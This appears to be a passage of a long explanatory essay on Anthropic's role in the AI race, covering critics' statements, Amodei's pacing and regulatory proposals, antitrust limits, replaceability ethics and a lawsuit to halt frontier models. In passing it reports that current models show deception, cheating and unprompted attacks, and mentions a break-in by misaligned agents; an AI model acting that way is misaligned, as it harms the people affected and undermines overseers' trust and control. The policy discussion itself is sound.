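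The two lists mostly cover different things. Calvin's first four points concern speed, and calling them ordinary business is close to agreeing with him, because he objects that a leading AI company's ordinary business makes AI advance faster. On Amodei's list, the chip controls and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies could slow some rivals, and the Mythos delay held back a product. The other six items concern safeguards, law, openness and conduct. They may have reduced risk a great deal, but they don't offset the acceleration Calvin alleges.

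The remark about second place is also stronger than Amodei's considered view, since he grants that the race to the top can still work, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The same objection appeared in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It concludes that Anthropic, which races to build the AI it warns about, "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, weakening its scaling policy in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. About 430 people had signed the statement by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026).

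People who rarely agree about AI signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Sheldon Lee Glashow, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and the mathematicians Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford. Safety researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and leaders of groups that want to pause AI also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they all recognise how dangerous a company becomes when it persuades itself that its dominance serves everyone.

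Such a broad coalition is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic's claim to be different, but not that Anthropic speeds up the field, because Verdon would be unlikely to object if it did. Some signatories also have companies or causes that Anthropic's policies could hurt. The statement says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and criticises Anthropic in particular for using a reputation for safety while racing.

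In his essay of November 30, published 12 days after the statement, Amodei defends the strategy that the signatories reject. He repeats that Anthropic's example reduces the total risk, and describes new steps to slow down. One signatory, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had asked for something like this. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who takes on the building of superintelligence has a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to require building it.

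### From investing in safety to pacing

By then Amodei had changed his argument. In September he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do.

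He still thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show deception, cheating and unprompted attacks, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, in his sense, does not stop training or research.

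His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that someone can verify any promise to slow down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

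Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two require rivals and governments to act. The November essay turned the plan into an outline for a US law with five principles, which InfoQ describes in some detail.

| Principle | What a frontier developer would face |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before each new training run or internal deployment, and disclosure of serious incidents |
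| Testing and audits | Outside tests, with government power to stop a release, a deployment or training |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent staff inside the company with access like that of employees |
| Speed limits on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much better model may help improve later ones, which a regulator could extend |
| Pacing the frontier | No further training or deployment past set capability levels without matching safeguards |

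The waiting period would cover only research that makes AI more capable. A company could use a new model for safety work as soon as it had confirmed that the model was safe. The waiting period targets the newest way a leader speeds up the field. It would probably also require the biggest sacrifice from the leader, which would have to keep its best model out of its own capabilities research.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoQ, OpenAI proposes that the limit rise as safety, security and alignment improve, and that a developer have to prove its safeguards are adequate before a model passes each capability level. OpenAI reasons that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their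 understanding even if its goals were perfectly aligned with theirs. Pachocki had earlier suggested that companies promise not to pass an agreed level of ability until they reach a specific goal, such as a better way of monitoring models than reading their written reasoning.

The two plans overlap most on capability levels. Anthropic relies more on a law and OpenAI more on a common standard, but neither has an agreed number so far. Readers of both announcements were suspicious, and many accused the companies of putting on a show.

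David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, made the most detailed complaint. Amodei says he wants rules that fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Sacks replied that a sample bill from Anthropic's lobbyists would cover any model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what he says today's best models use, and would also count later training. He said a start-up that adapted a downloadable model of that size could face audits and embedded evaluators. If Sacks has read the bill correctly, the threshold is hard to defend as a way to control the pace of frontier development. In some formal models, fewer competitors make a race safer, but a rule that keeps out small companies far behind the leaders would do little to slow the race.

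### Completion or concession

Amodei presents pacing as part of the race to the top. Anthropic opened itself to evaluators first, the White House Accord then encouraged similar steps at other companies, and a law would require them of all developers. This fits Anthropic's 2023 description of its scaling policy as a prototype for regulation. Other labs have influenced Anthropic too. InfoQ notes that Amodei, in a footnote to his essay, credits OpenAI with assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer, which the first of his five principles would require of everyone.

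On speed, however, Amodei now concedes a good deal. Rivals can copy a classifier without falling behind, and it can appeal to job candidates. But a company that slows down loses its place, and customers have little reason to reward it, since they want the better model sooner. Amodei now argues that self-restraint by companies can't solve the problem, because a single company that abandons caution can put the public at risk even if most of the others are careful. Critics of the race to the top had been making much the same point.

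Pacing addresses a problem that the original argument left unsolved. Other companies may copy a careful company's safeguards if those take little time, but only a shared limit is likely to make them slow down. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has made the world less safe. Its position at the frontier gave METR something to measure and gave Amodei's warning more weight than a bystander's would have had. But if the law is never passed, any acceleration Anthropic has caused will remain, and the world will gain only the safeguards that spread without legislation.

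### Antitrust law

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products could easily look like such an agreement. A company may still slow down on its own for any reason, publish its safety methods, or join rivals in lobbying for a law.

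Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a national society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court answered that the law rests on the assumption that competition is good, and that arguments for exempting an industry should be made to Congress. AI companies could argue that their case is different because the danger falls on outsiders and could be catastrophic, but a court might give them the same answer.

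The kind of promise that pacing seems to need is therefore legally risky. In the formal models, a company slows down when it can expect its rival to do so too. The simplest way to create that expectation is to say "we will stop if you stop", but that statement is also the most likely to count as an offer to make an illegal agreement. Pachocki's proposal that companies jointly promise not to pass a set level would carry this risk unless the government authorised it. Separate announcements, like those of November 30, are legally safer, but each company can withdraw its own at any time.

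Congress could remove the obstacle for American companies by requiring the limit or permitting them to agree on one, but the law would not bind developers in China. That is why Amodei's plan has a third step, and why he wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment alongside any American speed limit.

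## Whether "others would do it anyway" justifies taking part

Until a law or treaty binds every serious developer, each company can say that its rivals would continue if it stopped. Even if they would, no measurement can settle whether a company is justified in adding to a grave risk because someone less careful would otherwise do so.

### The 15% and the 30%

An example from an online debate about Anthropic supports taking part. In it, the chance of disaster is 15% if Anthropic builds AGI first and 30% if another company does, so taking part seems to halve the risk. If the disaster is human extinction, each percentage point of risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, given a population of about 8 billion. Anyone who could cut the risk by 15 points would need a very good reason to refuse.

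But Anthropic can take part and still not be first. If it has a one in four chance of being first, the risk is 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%, a reduction of 3.75 percentage points instead of 15. Any danger added by speeding up its rivals makes that reduction smaller. Rivals would also build AGI after Anthropic did, so being first helps only if it shapes how people use the technology and which rules govern it.

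The comparison also assumes that somebody will build AGI soon. A participant in the same debate guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, AGI would arrive 5 to 10 years later, because most other developers follow their lead. Governments could also impose a halt. The table includes that possibility, with an invented 5% risk of disaster after a halt, since someone might still build AGI later or in secret. If there is no halt, the risks are 26.25% with Anthropic and 30% without it.

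| Anthropic's effect on the odds of a halt | Chance of a halt if it takes part | Chance if it stays out | Risk if it takes part | Risk if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 24.1% | 27.5% |
| Makes a halt likelier | 20% | 10% | 22.0% | 27.5% |
| Makes a halt less likely | 10% | 30% | 24.1% | 22.5% |

In the last row, the world is safer without Anthropic, even though Anthropic is still twice as safe as its rivals. So the company's effect on politics can matter more than how careful it is.

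The evidence on that effect is mixed. CA23, though critical of Anthropic's strategy, says commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and Anthropic helped pass California's SB 53. But Mowshowitz thought the draft federal bill that leaked from the company in October was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accuses the wider industry of warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards.

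Leaving the race could also affect politics. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. His post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune. A frontier company that closed for the same reason would presumably get far more attention. But Forlini complained that Coxon hadn't said what people should do about the danger, and public alarm may not lead to a law unless it comes with a proposal.

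### Who makes the estimate

The people best placed to estimate the 15% and the 30% often own shares in the company they're judging. Most people who defend Anthropic from the inside would gain from a higher valuation, but Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from one.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger of AI to sell their products. He points out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more.

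This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it supports only the 30% figure. An employee can be honest about that figure and still set Anthropic's too low at 15%. If the true figure for Anthropic were 25%, a one in four chance of being first would reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points instead of 3.75.

Both money and fear can bias people. Ivan Vendrov, who was at Anthropic about three years ago, recalls in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) that a "fear-greed complex" paralysed him there. Someone who both fears that somebody worse will win and hopes for a fortune has two motives to build faster, and may not be able to tell which one is influencing them.

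### Marginal risk and total risk

The replaceability argument is the claim that others would do the same thing anyway. A company that relies on it judges its release by marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what already exists, rather than by total risk, the danger from all the models together. Several companies' safety policies now take rivals' models into account in some form.

Suppose five companies each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and society would accept a total risk of 5%. Each company can truthfully report that its own release adds less than 3 percentage points to the total. But together they create a risk of 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, nearly three times the limit.

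Marginal risk can be even more misleading when the dangers overlap. If all five models give the same help with a weapon, and that help carries a 14% chance of catastrophe once anyone sells it, withdrawing one model leaves the total risk at 14%. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero.

Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one company can change alone. Total risk shows whether the industry should continue, and only an authority with power over all five companies can act on it. A company that cites its low marginal risk therefore has a strong reason to want such an authority.

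### Glover and the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory that simply tells George to accept ignores his integrity, the special responsibility people have for their own actions. A safety-minded AI researcher is in a similar position, except that George would be trying to slow the work down.

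Jonathan Glover examined excuses such as "If I don't do it, someone else will" in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He grants that this one is very hard to dispute for anyone who judges acts wholly or mainly by their consequences. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the paper, Glover accepts the conclusion where an act truly makes no difference, but thinks such cases are rarer than they look.

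In one of Glover's examples, 100 villagers each have a lunch of 100 beans, and 100 bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take every lunch. Under his "principle of divisibility", each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, which here is 100 beans, or one whole lunch. By this reasoning, a company whose contribution to a shared danger is too small to measure is still responsible for its share.

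The principle does not cover cases where several companies create the same danger. Glover treats sharp thresholds differently, as in an election, where extra votes change nothing once a candidate has enough to win. A fifth company that sells the same dangerous help as four others is like one of those extra votes.

Kagan (2011) describes the general problem, in which a large group's acts are bad overall although no single act seems to make a difference. One answer is to count each act's chance of making a difference. A company with a 1% chance of setting off a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened adds one percentage point of risk, even though it will probably change nothing.

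Glover also considers side effects, including what he calls spirals. When a few voters desert a political party, for example, others see less point in supporting it. He adds that acts of moral independence reduce the social pressure on everyone else. A Hungarian in a similar online debate remembered people using the replaceability argument to excuse working for the secret police. In the 1980s more and more people refused, with fewer and fewer consequences, so those who went along may have been less replaceable than they thought. Coxon seems to have hoped for such a spiral. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

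Other critics reject deciding the question by calculating consequences. If an assassin about to kill two people offers to spare one if you kill the other, killing that person is still murder under the law. These critics defend a similar rule against racing to build a technology that could kill everyone. They argue that people under pressure calculate consequences badly, so a fixed rule gives better results. Defenders of Anthropic reply that the rule against murder works because nearly everyone follows it, whereas if one company refused to build the technology, the others would continue.

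### Joining, leaving and staying out

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help shape Claude's character, accepts much of the case against his employer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify that risk. In his view, the only viable justification for building superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway, though he considers some versions of that argument plainly bad, such as wanting to be part of the action.

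He joined because he thinks working there might be the best way he can help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Imagining the industry without it makes him feel worse, though he warns that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. But his decision doesn't depend on Anthropic doing more good than harm, since he believes a person can do valuable safety work inside an organisation that does harm overall.

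A common reply is that Anthropic should stop, because it should follow the rule it wants every company to follow. Carlsmith answers that some competitors would continue whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as deciding theirs. This is a good answer to the claim that stopping alone would end the race, but it doesn't show that a company may do whatever its least scrupulous rival does.

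Carlsmith also says he will arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave Anthropic or see his shares lose value. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe.

Some people chose not to take part. One declined to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of, or taking part in, something he thought increased the risk, and partly to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour. An early investor replied that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have got it from someone else. A machine learning expert who quit working on AI capabilities about ten years ago doesn't know how much difference quitting made. Several of the expert's ideas were years ahead of their time, but they might have failed in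 practice.

### Consent and the lawsuit

Even if Anthropic lowers the total risk, nobody asked the public to accept the risk that Anthropic itself creates. Carlsmith agrees that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone alive.

Supporters can reply that the public hasn't agreed to the danger from rivals either, and would choose the smaller risk if asked. Doctors similarly presume consent when they treat an unconscious patient, but they do so because the patient can't answer, while citizens can through elections and laws.

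Another reply is that drivers and power stations also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, but those activities have licences, safety rules and insurance. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's share-sale filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Compensation can't make up for the lack of consent if nobody can pay it or nobody survives to receive it.

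The Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits filed the complaint on November 12, 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that the nonprofits call this a public nuisance and point to both past incidents and future harm.

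Much of the complaint's opening consists of the defendants' own warnings:

| Speaker | Warning |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2015 | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" |
| Elon Musk, 2014 | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | About a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AGI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity" |

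These statements make it hard for the companies to plead ignorance, but they don't refute the replaceability argument, because people who make it already concede that the technology is dangerous. The complaint challenges that argument directly when it says that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable".

Suing all five companies together also answers part of the "others would do it anyway" argument. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI alone from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesman replied that policies should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company", as Claims Journal reports. An order against all five would remove that complaint for most frontier AI development in the United States, though developers in China could continue. Such an order may be hard to win. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported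 lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI disaster.

### The same reasoning, company after company

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.) They and others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023, after accusing both OpenAI and Google of neglecting the danger.

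Founders meant each new company to be a safer alternative to those before it, but each one also added a competitor. In Gan's model, adding a third lab to the race makes a catastrophe considerably more likely. A founder's intentions also don't guarantee that the company will act carefully later. xAI, for example, received an F in the Future of Life Institute's Index.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that other people's misuse of a reason doesn't make it false. Anthropic has the highest grade in the same Index, and if everyone who worries about AI had stayed away, the industry would consist only of people who don't worry about it. Both points are fair, but the argument equally encourages every founder who believes they can start a company half as dangerous as every other, and at most one of them can be right.

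Glover's paper discusses a related worry, that people who believe harmless-seeming exceptions are permissible will use the idea to rationalise terrible behaviour. A company could guard against this by saying in advance what evidence would make it leave the race. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may at some point have reached the stage where it should leave unilaterally and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would leave in that case.
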